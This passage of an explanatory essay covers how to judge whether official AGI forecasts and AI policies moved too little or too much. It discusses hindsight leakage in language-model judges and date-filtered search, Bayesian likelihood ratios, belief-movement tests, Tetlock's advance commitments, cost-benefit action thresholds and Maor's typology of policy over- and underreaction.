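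The models' forecasts benefited from information from after the cutoff, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned it, so the reasoning was no guide to whether a model had used it. Models trained to reason produced the cleanest explanations and showed the larger gaps. Fischhoff's students had similar trouble when he asked them to ignore an ending they had read. Li and colleagues also checked whether the later questions were harder by comparing two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. The model whose training data covered that period scored 0.136, and the one whose data stopped earlier scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on events that neither model's training data covered.

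The alternative is to train a model only on old text. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only web pages that an archive had collected by that year. Tests confirmed that each model's knowledge stopped at its cutoff year. But the models have only 1.3 billion parameters, and the versions for 2013, 2017 and 2024 scored between 23 and 24 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. A 2020 model this weak would be free of hindsight but could not weigh the evidence available that year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its own date-limited models as a conservative lower bound. GPT-3 has an early cutoff because of when it was trained, but it contradicted itself in long passages and would judge a long record poorly.

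Small models can still help to measure hindsight. Yan and colleagues used their models to classify news headlines as good or bad for a company's share price. The 2024 model predicted the next day's returns better than models trained on no data from the year in question, and the difference estimates how much knowledge of later events improved the predictions. A reviewer could give the same AI policy record to an early and a late model of the same design and measure how much their answers differ.

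Even a strict training cutoff can let later text through. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) warns that a developer's stated cutoff doesn't prove that later stages of training used no newer data. It adds that larger models memorise more, so the most capable models for judging a forecast are also the most likely to have memorised the outcome.

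### Leaks through search

A judge that searches for its own evidence can learn the outcome from the results. This is foreknowledge leakage, in which later information reaches a person or model that is supposed to judge from an earlier date. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) checked 502 search records by hand and estimated that about 1.65 per cent of all search results contained leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) found 137 leaks in 10,000 already filtered results (1.37 per cent).

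Even at a leak rate of 1.65 per cent per result, a judge who reads 100 results has about an 81 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak (1 − 0.9835^100), if leaks are independent. Real leaks probably cluster on certain subjects, which would lower that chance. Alur and colleagues found that leaks barely affected their system's accuracy. Its Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166 when they assumed that it had no skill on the most suspect questions.

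Ordinary search engines perform much worse. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used Google's date filter to find pages from before each of 393 questions with known answers had opened. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page gave strong evidence of the outcome, and for 41 per cent a page stated it outright. A model given only pages with strong evidence or the answer had a Brier score of 0.108 (lower is better), compared with 0.242 when given only clean pages. That test used questions already known to have a revealing page, so it is better evidence of how much leaks can distort results than of how much they usually do.

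Older dates are riskier because web pages have had longer to change. More than 46 per cent of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with about 27 per cent for questions from 2025. The leaks are easy to miss. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 had entries up to 2023, and an article from 2016 linked to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

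Hindsight can bias the choice of sources even when every source predates the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "wuhan", limited to dates before the pandemic, that returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only later. A person compiling a record of AI in 2020 has the same problem, because anyone who knows what happened later will look for papers on scaling laws first. It is safer to work from copies saved at the time and to choose papers by a fixed rule, such as including everything a leading conference accepted that year.

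### Errors that remain with clean evidence

A judge with no foreknowledge may still forecast badly. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 500 tasks about the direction of AI research and a closed library of earlier papers. The agents often cited relevant papers but predicted the wrong development. Wu and colleagues tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The models were overconfident and did little better than guessing when predicting whether an advance would happen. They also dated the advances too late, by a median of four months to more than two years, depending on the model.

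Some of that lateness comes from how Wu and colleagues chose their events. Every advance on the list had happened by March 2026, so even a fair forecaster who allowed for a longer wait would tend to give dates that were too late. Still, a model that tends to give late dates would make a sceptical official of 2020 look sounder than the evidence warranted. Alur and colleagues report an error that can have the opposite effect: models tend to hedge towards 50 per cent, giving perhaps 60 per cent where 85 would be right. Hedging raises the estimate for an unlikely event, so an official who gave AGI a well-founded 5 per cent might look late beside a model that estimated 15.

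A reviewer can measure both errors by testing the model on questions from the same years about unrelated topics, such as elections or commodity prices, and then adjust the model's estimates. The test questions should not be about AI, because correcting the model against the known pace of AI progress would bring back the hindsight that the blind judge was meant to remove.

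## Testing whether a belief moved too little or too much

An official whose 2018 AGI forecast matched those of competent forecasters may still have reacted too weakly to GPT-3 or too strongly to ChatGPT. To judge that, a reviewer needs a rule for how far new evidence should move a belief. Probability theory provides one, and the reviewer can apply it without knowing whether AGI arrived.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

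Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A 5 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 means odds of 1 to 19. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises those odds to 2 to 19, which is 2 chances in 21, or about 9.5 per cent. The table also shows a starting probability of 20 per cent, because the fairest reading of the White House letter of October 2016 is a range of 5 to 20 per cent.

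| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worthless evidence) | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 33% |
| 4 | 17% | 50% |
| 10 | 34% | 71% |
| 19 | 50% | 83% |

An official who put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 5 per cent in 2016, and kept it there after reading about scaling laws and GPT-3, treated that evidence as nearly worthless. A critic can dispute this without knowing the outcome. Suppose the critic thinks a model like GPT-3 had a 60 per cent chance of appearing by 2020 if AGI was going to arrive by 2036, and a 30 per cent chance if it was not. The ratio is 2, so the official should have moved to 9.5 per cent. The official might reply that companies were going to build larger language models anyway, so the second figure should be 50 per cent. That makes the ratio 1.2 and the new estimate 5.9 per cent. They now disagree about how likely GPT-3 was if AGI was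 not coming by 2036, and both can argue from papers published at the time.

Sometimes even the direction of an update was debatable. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), one reader recalls that some people built on the cost objection to OpenAI's compute trend. They thought the trend would become unaffordable by 2025 and expected a slump in AI unless AGI came first. For someone who reasoned this way, the fast growth of compute could be evidence against AGI by 2036.

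Critics can also exaggerate by counting the same evidence more than once. They can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one allows for the evidence already counted. If the scaling laws, GPT-3 and Chinchilla each had a ratio of 4, the combined ratio would be 64, which would raise an official's estimate from 5 to 77 per cent. But GPT-3 partly confirmed what the scaling laws had predicted four months earlier, so it was less surprising to anyone who had read them. If GPT-3 and Chinchilla each added only a factor of 1.5, the combined ratio would be 9 and the estimate would be 32 per cent. Contrary evidence has a ratio below 1. Adding the slowdown in compute growth that Lyzhov pointed out in 2021, with a ratio of 0.7, would lower the estimate to 25 per cent.

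Time passing without AGI is also evidence. If an official in 2016 gave AGI a 5 per cent chance by 2036, spread evenly over the 20 years, then after ten years without AGI the chance for the remaining ten is only about 2.5 per cent. An official who still said 5 per cent by 2036 when asked in 2026 had therefore raised the estimate above what the passage of time alone implied, by a likelihood ratio of about 2. The fall due to time is smaller if the official always thought that AGI would come late in the period or not at all.

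### How far a sound belief can be expected to move

Carlsmith explains that a rational forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of the next change, although people sometimes argue that such a forecaster would make the change at once. A person who is 99 per cent sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, can be 99 per cent sure of becoming more confident. The small chance of a large fall balances the large chance of a small rise, so the average of the possible future beliefs equals the present one. Likewise, an official who gives an event a 5 per cent chance should expect that estimate to drift towards zero in most cases and rise steeply in a few. A long run of small changes in one direction therefore doesn't prove that someone updated badly.

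The average limits how often large rises can happen. According to Carlsmith, nobody should see more than a 1 in *x* chance that their own probability will ever grow *x* times larger. An official at 5 per cent should see at most a 50 per cent chance of ever reaching 10 per cent, and at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 50. If the chance of reaching 50 per cent were 20 per cent, AGI would be expected in half of those cases, so they alone would make AGI 10 per cent likely, double what the official claimed to believe.

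The bound can also be expressed as a bet, which is how *The diachronic Bayesian* (2025), a statistics paper, models the testing of changing beliefs. At the official's prices, a ticket that pays £100 if AGI arrives by 2036 first cost £5 and later cost £50. Someone who bought at the first price and sold at the second would have received ten times the stake. If the official's prices were fair, a strategy of waiting to sell at £50 could succeed at most one time in ten.

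Large falls can be much more common. An official who starts at 50 per cent can have up to a 53 per cent chance of dropping to 5 per cent at some point, because the chance that AGI won't arrive only has to rise from 50 to 95 per cent. Such a drop is therefore weak evidence that the official was too alarmed at the start. A fall from 95 to 50 per cent would be stronger evidence, because it has at most a 10 per cent chance of happening.

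Carlsmith found an error of this kind in his own work without waiting for events. In an earlier report he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance of the advanced AI systems that might cause it at 65 per cent. These figures implied that if such systems were built, he would be about 92 per cent sure of avoiding catastrophe. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, so the 5 per cent was too low by his own standards. If an official thought much more capable AI was likely but AGI very unlikely, a reviewer can similarly ask how probable AGI would have seemed to that official once the expected progress had happened.

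### Comparing movement with certainty gained

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that uses only a person's series of probabilities, so a reviewer can apply it without knowing what evidence the person saw or how strong it was. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50 per cent, and zero when p is 0 or 100 per cent. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

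They illustrate this with the chance of getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, which starts at 25 per cent. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, so the movement is 0.25², or 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50 per cent and then goes to either 0 or 100 per cent, for a movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16. This equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, all of which has gone by the end.

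The proof uses the fact that, in a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1) × (p − next p). A sound forecaster's next probability equals the current one on average, so the product averages zero, and movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

A hypothetical government office publishes five estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. The last column shows the likelihood ratio that would justify each change.

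| Year | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | – | 0.0475 | – |
| 2019 | 5% | 0 | 0.0475 | 1 |
| 2021 | 8% | 0.0009 | 0.0736 | 1.7 |
| 2023 | 20% | 0.0144 | 0.1600 | 2.9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 0.0900 | 0.2500 | 4 |

The total movement is 0.105. Uncertainty should have fallen by about that much, but it rose by 0.2025, so the excess is 0.105 + 0.2025, or 0.308.

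The office's score is the same whether or not AGI arrives. The last belief goes from 50 per cent to 100 if it arrives and to 0 if it doesn't, and either change adds 0.25 of movement and removes 0.25 of uncertainty. The scores match exactly only because the office ended at 50 per cent, where the first bracket in the formula is zero. From any other probability, the outcome would change the score, and a reviewer who wanted to avoid hindsight would have to stop before the end of the series.

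Augenblick and Rabin call a positive score excess movement. The score measures a tendency to move towards 50 per cent, so a positive score doesn't mean that the office's forecast was excessive. It would be positive if the office began too low and later corrected itself, in which case its early forecasts were late. It would also be positive if 5 per cent was right all along and the office became too enthusiastic in 2023 and 2025. A third possibility is that both beliefs were sound and the evidence was surprising. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

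The reviewer can use the last column of the table to check each step against the dated evidence record. If the evidence that came out between 2023 and 2025 was four times as probable in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the last rise was justified. If the evidence from 2016 to 2019 also deserved a ratio of 2 and the office gave it 1, the office was slow in those years.

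### How much data the movement test needs

A score of 0.308 looks large next to the office's starting uncertainty of 0.0475. Including the final step to 0 or 100 per cent, its total movement would be 0.355, more than seven times what it should have expected in 2016. But one series is weak evidence. Because movement is never negative, it can't often be many times its average, but this only implies that a sound forecaster starting at 5 per cent would move this much no more than 13 per cent of the time. The simpler rule about reaching 50 per cent gives a slightly tighter limit of 10 per cent. Neither limit is low enough to meet the 5 per cent level at which researchers usually reject a hypothesis. Meeting it would take a total movement of 0.95, roughly equal to five moves between 5 and 50 per cent, counting each direction separately.

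Critics also tend to notice the forecasters who changed most. If ten officials with independent evidence each started at 5 per cent, one could reach 50 per cent without any of them making a mistake. A reviewer who picks out that official afterwards can't use the 10 per cent chance of a single official rising that far to measure how suspicious the change was.

The test is even less useful for an official whose forecast hardly moved. Someone who stays at 5 per cent shows no movement and no excess movement until the question is settled. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no cut-off can show that a single series of forecasts moved too little, because tiny movements are normal for some kinds of evidence. They describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances very slightly, and if he never makes one, the total movement is close to zero. Officials of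 2020 are usually accused of barely reacting. The movement test can't establish that charge from one official's forecasts, so the reviewer has to argue about likelihood ratios instead.

The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the main version of their test. A government whose forecasts all began at 5 per cent would need about 63 resolved questions to expect that much movement. In their simulations, the test detected mild underreaction 13 per cent of the time with 10 series of forecasts and 63 per cent of the time with 100.

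They also applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than their gain in certainty justified. Those who scored high in the first half of a year tended to score high in the second half, which suggests a lasting habit. But an algorithm's estimates of the odds during baseball games moved about 7 per cent too little. So a reviewer shouldn't assume that forecasters in general update too little or too much.

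Few governments publish a single numerical probability for AGI, let alone 63 forecasts. Converting words into numbers can also create apparent movement when nobody has changed their mind. When the White House changed "very unlikely" to "unlikely" between October and December 2016, the midpoint on the intelligence agencies' scale went from 12.5 to 32.5 per cent. That gives an excess of 0.15 in ten weeks, about half the invented office's score over nine years, and an editor deleting "very" could explain all of it. Augenblick and Rabin show that random errors in reported beliefs always push the score up. Their volunteers' errors would have had to be implausibly large to account for the 20 per cent, but errors in official wording may well be that large.

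### Overreacting to weak news and underreacting to strong news

Whether people move too far or not far enough depends partly on how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told 500 people about two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. A computer chose a deck at random and drew one card, and participants gave the probability that it had come from each deck. Varying the mix of suits produced 16 strengths of evidence, from nearly worthless to a likelihood ratio of about 20. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the right answer hard to calculate but left its direction obvious.

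Almost everyone moved their beliefs in the right direction. On average, participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting when the correct answer was 64 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Earlier experiments mostly found underreaction, but they used stronger evidence.

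The researchers measure strength as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, S, and fitted this formula to the answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

The table applies the formula to an official who starts at 5 per cent. Participants in this experiment started at 50 per cent, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| True likelihood ratio | Perceived ratio | Correct new estimate | Estimate from perceived ratio |
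|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 17% | 14% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 34% | 22% |
| 19 | 7.4 | 50% | 28% |

The error on one weak item is tiny, but such errors add up. An office that reacted in this way to ten separate announcements, each with a true ratio of 1.05, would raise its probability from 5 per cent to about 11 per cent, when it should have reached 8. The same office would stop at 28 per cent after a breakthrough that should have taken it to 50. Its forecast could therefore be excessive after a year of ordinary product launches and late after a breakthrough.

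This happens because people know which way a piece of news should move their belief but are unsure how far, so they assume a moderate amount. The errors were larger among participants who scored badly on a short reasoning test, and in early rounds, before people had practised. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 500 people, when the starting probability was a third or a quarter. In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chances as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket has little effect on the result, and underreacted in the fourth, when it can decide the game.

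Augenblick and colleagues then studied people with money at stake, using about 260,000 sporting events on a betting exchange and roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. They couldn't observe the strength of the news, so they used the time left until the outcome as a proxy. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off. In the final two weeks before an option expired, its price moved the right amount or too little.

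AGI by 2036 is a distant outcome, and most daily AI news is weak evidence about it, so these results suggest that people who follow the news closely are at risk of overreacting. But the theory assumes that people pay attention and know the direction of the evidence, so it does not predict overreaction from an official who never read about AI. When people are unsure of the direction, the theory predicts that they will generally react too little. GPT-3's mixed scores, for example, looked encouraging to some experts and discouraging to others.

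### Errors and revisions

If forecasts have known outcomes, the reviewer can check whether forecasters should have revised them further. In 2015 the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko published a test based on this equation:

outcome − latest forecast = a + b × (latest forecast − previous forecast)

The left-hand side is the error that remained after the last revision. The test estimates a and b from many forecasts. If a forecaster used all the evidence, the errors would be unrelated to the revisions, so b would be zero. A positive b means outcomes tend to exceed the revised forecast after an upward revision, so the forecaster underreacted. A negative b means the forecaster tended to overshoot.

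If an agency raises its forecast of the best AI score on a test from 40 to 50 and the result is 60, it has moved 10 points and is still 10 points short. If this were typical, b would be 1, and the agency would be moving half as far as it should. In general, a forecaster moves 1/(1 + b) as far as it should. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found b to be about 1.2 for the average inflation forecast of American professional forecasters, so the average moved a little less than half as far as it should have.

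The average of a group's forecasts can move too little even when each forecaster reacts correctly to the news they have noticed. If each has noticed a different part of the news, the average moves less than it would if everyone had seen everything. A survey of AI researchers that lags behind events therefore doesn't show that the typical researcher is stubborn.

The regression uses outcomes, but it avoids the usual hindsight bias because it tests for a pattern in errors across many forecasts instead of relying on a single miss. It can't be used on forecasts of AGI by 2036, which nobody can score yet. For forecasts of benchmark scores, the main obstacle is that many of the errors have the same cause. A fair test would therefore need revised forecasts from several periods, including some in which AI progress fell short of expectations.

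### Stating in advance what would change a forecast

Philip Tetlock measured more directly how far experts should have changed their beliefs. In a study of political experts published in 2005, he asked some of them, before an event, how confident they were in their own view of the situation, how likely the event was if they were right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. The last two answers gave the likelihood ratio in advance. Once the outcome was known, he could compare the experts' new beliefs with the ones their own figures required.

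The method suits disputes about AI. For example, an adviser in 2020 might be 90 per cent confident that larger language models will soon stop improving. The adviser gives a system a 10 per cent chance of scoring 50 per cent on a hard mathematics test by 2022 if this view is right, and a 60 per cent chance if it is wrong. If a system then reaches that score by 2022, the odds on the adviser's view fall from 9:1 to 1.5:1, so the adviser's confidence should drop from 90 to 60 per cent. An adviser who still reports 85 per cent has moved too little, judged by the probabilities they gave before the result.

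Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes who were surprised by a result moved their beliefs about 59 per cent of the required distance, and hedgehogs only 19 per cent. In some exercises, the hedgehogs moved the wrong way. Few experts of either kind considered other people's views unless asked. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book lists the excuses experts gave for keeping their beliefs, including that they had been wrong only about the timing, that the event had nearly gone their way, and that they had been unlucky.

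Such excuses are sometimes true. An official who said in 2020 that AI would not write working programs by 2025 could fairly claim to have been wrong about the date but right about the obstacles. That claim is easier to check if the official wrote down beforehand how much a result in 2022 would count against the belief in those obstacles.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues applied advance commitments to AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Moving from the sceptics' figure to the concerned group's would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, and a sceptic should see at most a 0.6 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 per cent.

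The project's data page, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, shows with an example how to find out what evidence matters to someone. A forecaster called Eve puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 per cent. She sees a 15 per cent chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but says she would stay at 3 per cent if that happened, so for her the attack has a likelihood ratio of 1. If she raised her forecast after such an attack, a reviewer could ask what she had learned that she had not already allowed for.

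A government could publish its forecasts with commitments about how it would revise them. For example, it might give AGI by 2036 a 5 per cent chance and name a test that it thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of passing within two years. It could commit to raising its forecast to 23 per cent if AI passed and lowering it to 3 per cent otherwise. These figures are consistent, since 10 per cent of 23 plus 90 per cent of 3 is 5. If AI passed and the government stayed at 5 per cent, a critic would have a strong case that it was late. The government could still argue that the test was flawed, for instance because answers had leaked into the training data, but it would have to produce evidence.

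### The changing AGI dates of 2023 to 2026

Several well-known forecasters have published more than one AGI forecast with dates and some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. Over 2025, many moved later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland (who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*), Anthropic head Dario Amodei, forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community, but Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the group who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

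The forecasters' changes of direction are weak evidence that they were following the mood of the moment. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated how often a sound belief could go back and forth between 20 and 30 per cent. The probability can be as high as 58 per cent for going up and down once, but it is below half of 1 per cent for doing so ten times. The forecasters changed direction only twice. If one of them had put AGI by 2036 at 30 per cent, then 50, 40 and 60, the total movement would be only 0.09, while a single series starting at 30 per cent would need about 2.5 to fail the movement test.

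The forecasters also don't provide many independent series. They read the same news and one another's forecasts, so their agreement in early 2026 may reflect one piece of strong evidence or one shared overreaction. Their definitions of AGI differed, and some changed their definition from one forecast to the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario featured a "superhuman coder", which is easier to build than a machine that can do most cognitive work.

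Another difficulty is that most of these people gave a median date, the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive. Someone who reasons well can expect their median to move in a particular direction, even though they can't expect this of their probabilities. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 40 per cent chance of arriving in 2030 and a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2060, so their median is 2060. New evidence is equally likely to raise the chance for 2030 to 55 per cent or lower it to 25 per cent. The average is still 40 per cent, but the median either moves to 2030 or stays at 2060. This person can therefore expect their median to move 15 years earlier on average without making any mistake.

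A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later simply because time passes. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, if it hasn't already, will always put the median the same number of years ahead, so the date moves back by a year each year. This could explain some of the delay announced during 2025. To apply the movement test or the 10 per cent bound, the reviewer needs the same person's probability, recorded at several times, that AGI will arrive by a fixed date, such as the end of 2035.

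The comparison has to follow the same person, because a group's forecast can change when nobody in it has changed their mind. The researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 were not all the same people, and governments replace their ministers and advisers. If one administration calls AGI very unlikely and the next plans for it, the difference may come entirely from who was in office. To find out whether anyone had learned from the evidence, a reviewer would need statements from officials who served in both.

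## Judging the action apart from the belief

An official who updates their beliefs correctly can still choose the wrong policy, because the right choice also depends on what each measure costs and how much harm it would prevent. A 5 per cent chance of harm can justify a cheap measure even when a 40 per cent chance would not justify an expensive one. The reviewer therefore has to judge the action separately from the belief, using costs and benefits that officials could have estimated at the time.

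### The action threshold

Suppose AGI might arrive within ten years and cause a country a loss of £10 billion, some of which preparation could prevent. Call the probability of the loss p, its size L, the share of it that a measure would avert a, and the cost of the measure C. On average the measure saves p × a × L. It is worth having if that is more than C, which means:

p > C / (a × L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which the measure is worth taking. The table shows this threshold for two invented measures.

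| | Monitoring unit | Licensing scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £10 million | £1 billion |
| Share of the loss averted | 5% | 20% |
| Amount averted if the loss occurs | £500 million | £2 billion |
| Action threshold | 2% | 50% |
| Average saving at a 5% belief | £25 million | £100 million |
| Saving minus cost at a 5% belief | +£15 million | −£900 million |

A government that puts the chance of the loss at 5 per cent should set up the monitoring unit, even though it will probably never need the unit, and should turn down the licensing scheme. Its action is late if it adopts neither measure, although its belief may be sound, and excessive if it adopts both.

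A mistaken belief affects policy only if it puts the official on the wrong side of a threshold. Readings of the White House's October 2016 forecast and its December revision ranged from about 3 to 45 per cent. If AGI were certain to bring the loss, each of those figures would justify the unit but not the licensing scheme.

In the formula, p is the probability of the loss, which may be well below the probability of AGI. If an official gives AGI a 5 per cent chance and expects it to cause the loss in only one case in five, p is 1 per cent, which is too low to justify even the monitoring unit. The other figures matter just as much. If the unit averted 1 per cent of the loss instead of 5, its threshold would be 10 per cent. A critic therefore needs dated evidence about both how likely AGI was and what a measure would have achieved.

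### Measures that take years to prepare

Suppose the monitoring unit needs five years to recruit and train its staff, and the 5 per cent chance of the loss is spread evenly over ten years. Half of that chance falls before the unit is ready, and the remaining 2.5 per cent gives an average saving of £12.5 million, still more than the unit costs. If recruitment and training took seven years, the average saving within the ten years would be only £7.5 million, and the unit would not be worth starting.

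To have a five-year measure ready by 2030, a government has to start in 2025, so the reviewer should compare the threshold with what officials could have believed in 2025. Suppose the evidence supported a probability of 5 per cent then and 60 per cent by 2029. A government that waited until 2029 to set up the unit was late, because 5 per cent was already enough to justify it. But it was not late with a licensing scheme that also took five years to prepare, because the evidence in 2025 was far below the scheme's 50 per cent threshold, and by 2029 the scheme could not have been ready in time. The country would be partly unprotected without the scheme, even though officials had made no mistake in not starting it.

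Lead time can also weaken the claim that officials did too much. If a testing unit takes years to build, officials may have started it at the right time even if it has little to test and looks wasteful.

### Reversibility and the value of waiting

A measure can pass its threshold and still be premature if better evidence is coming. Suppose an official puts the chance of the loss at 60 per cent and expects evidence within a year that is equally likely to raise this to 90 per cent or lower it to 30. Committing to the licensing scheme now is worth £200 million on average, because 60 per cent of £2 billion is £1.2 billion and the scheme costs £1 billion. An official who waits will adopt the scheme only if the chance rises to 90 per cent, when the scheme is worth £800 million. There is a 50 per cent chance of that, so waiting is worth £400 million on average.

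The table compares four choices, assuming that cancelling the scheme after a year would limit its cost to £100 million. The last column starts from a belief of 40 per cent, which the evidence will either raise to 70 or lower to 10.

| Choice | Starting at 60% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Commit the full cost now | +£200 million | −£200 million |
| Start now and cancel if the evidence is unfavourable | +£350 million | +£150 million |
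| Wait a year with no loss of protection | +£400 million | +£200 million |
| Wait a year and avert only 15% of the loss | +£175 million | +£25 million |

If waiting does no harm, committing at 60 per cent is excessive, even though 60 is above the threshold. If a year's delay weakens the scheme, so that it averts 15 per cent of the loss instead of 20, waiting becomes the worst of the four choices at 60 per cent. With the same harm from delay, starting is still the best choice at 40 per cent, below the threshold, if the government can cancel cheaply. So the reviewer should ask how much of a measure officials could have undone. The budget may be a poor guide to this. A government can repeal a licensing law in a year, but that may not bring back companies that left because of it.

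Waiting has value only if evidence is likely to arrive and could change the decision. A government can also pay for evidence instead of waiting for it. Suppose an official who puts the probability at 5 per cent sees a one-in-twenty chance that the monitoring unit will find something that raises this estimate to 60 per cent. The licensing scheme would then be worth £200 million, so a one-in-twenty chance of finding this out is worth £10 million. That covers the unit's cost, even without counting any harm the unit prevents directly.

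### Maor's test for a disproportionate response

The political scientist Moshe Maor has tried to define overreaction and underreaction for public policy in general. *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (Maor, 2014) describes underreaction as a response to growing risk or opportunity that is systematically slow, insufficient or absent. A government underreacted if the benefit minus the cost of what it did is smaller than the benefit minus the cost of a sufficient and timely response.

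Maor notes that the same formula works for overreaction, with a more modest policy as the comparison. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (Maor, 2019) defines overreaction as a policy whose social costs bring no offsetting benefits. At a belief of 5 per cent, a government that does nothing is £15 million worse off on average than one with a monitoring unit, so it has underreacted. A government that adopts only the licensing scheme is £915 million worse off on average than one with the unit, so it has overreacted.

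The formula needs two restrictions before a reviewer can use it to judge officials. It includes both perceived and objective costs and benefits but doesn't set their relative weight, so a reviewer who places a high value on public reassurance may approve of a policy that another calls an overreaction. Maor treats this as part of the concept, but reviewers should state the weights they use. To avoid outcome bias, the reviewer also has to use the benefits that officials could have expected when they acted, not those that followed.

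Maor's four types of underreaction help separate mistaken beliefs from failures to act. The types apply to risks that grow over time while warnings accumulate.

| | Mainly held back from inside the organisation | Mainly held back from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Officials estimate the risk accurately | Directed: small steps in the right direction | Forced: officials give way to outside pressure and make only small changes |
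| Officials underestimate the risk | Symbolic: strong words and superficial change | No action |

Officials in the top row believe the right thing but do too little. A better forecast would not help them, but a change in the organisation's rules or in the law might. An outside constraint, such as fear of legal liability, can stop a government from reducing a risk it understands.

Governments may also do too much or too little on purpose. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that leaders who are vulnerable to voters sometimes overreact to please them or underreact to avoid blame, and that such policies can be effective. If so, a reviewer can't infer an excessive belief from an excessive measure. A minister who privately thinks AGI is far off may still announce a dramatic AI law because it is popular.

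### Accountability ping-pong

Blame affects later forecasts as well as reputations. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how critics attacked US intelligence for failing to connect the dots before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for connecting too many over Iraq's supposed weapons. They call this accountability ping-pong. An agency punished for a miss starts issuing warnings on weaker evidence. This produces false alarms and damages its credibility, so the agency demands stronger evidence again and eventually misses something else.

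The agency can go through this cycle without becoming more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers explain why with two overlapping bell curves, one for the evidence that precedes trouble and one for the evidence that precedes calm. Where the curves overlap, an analyst can choose which kind of error to risk but can't avoid both. Suppose the peaks are one standard deviation apart. An analyst who sets the warning threshold halfway between them catches 69 per cent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 31 per cent of harmless cases. If the analyst is blamed for a miss and lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, they catch 84 per cent of real dangers but raise a false alarm in 50 per cent of harmless cases.

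Better methods might separate the curves by two standard deviations instead of one. The analyst could then catch 84 per cent of dangers with only 16 per cent false alarms. Even a small improvement can justify the cost, since by the action threshold calculation a £5 million programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a £5 billion fiasco by a tenth of a percentage point.

If governments punish officials only for dismissing AGI, later officials have an incentive to exaggerate its chances. If governments punish only alarm, the next forecasts will probably be too relaxed. Officials can also escape both kinds of blame by being vague, for example by saying that AGI "could arrive sooner than expected", which is safe whatever happens. Tetlock and Mellers suspect that intelligence agencies avoid numbers partly for this reason.

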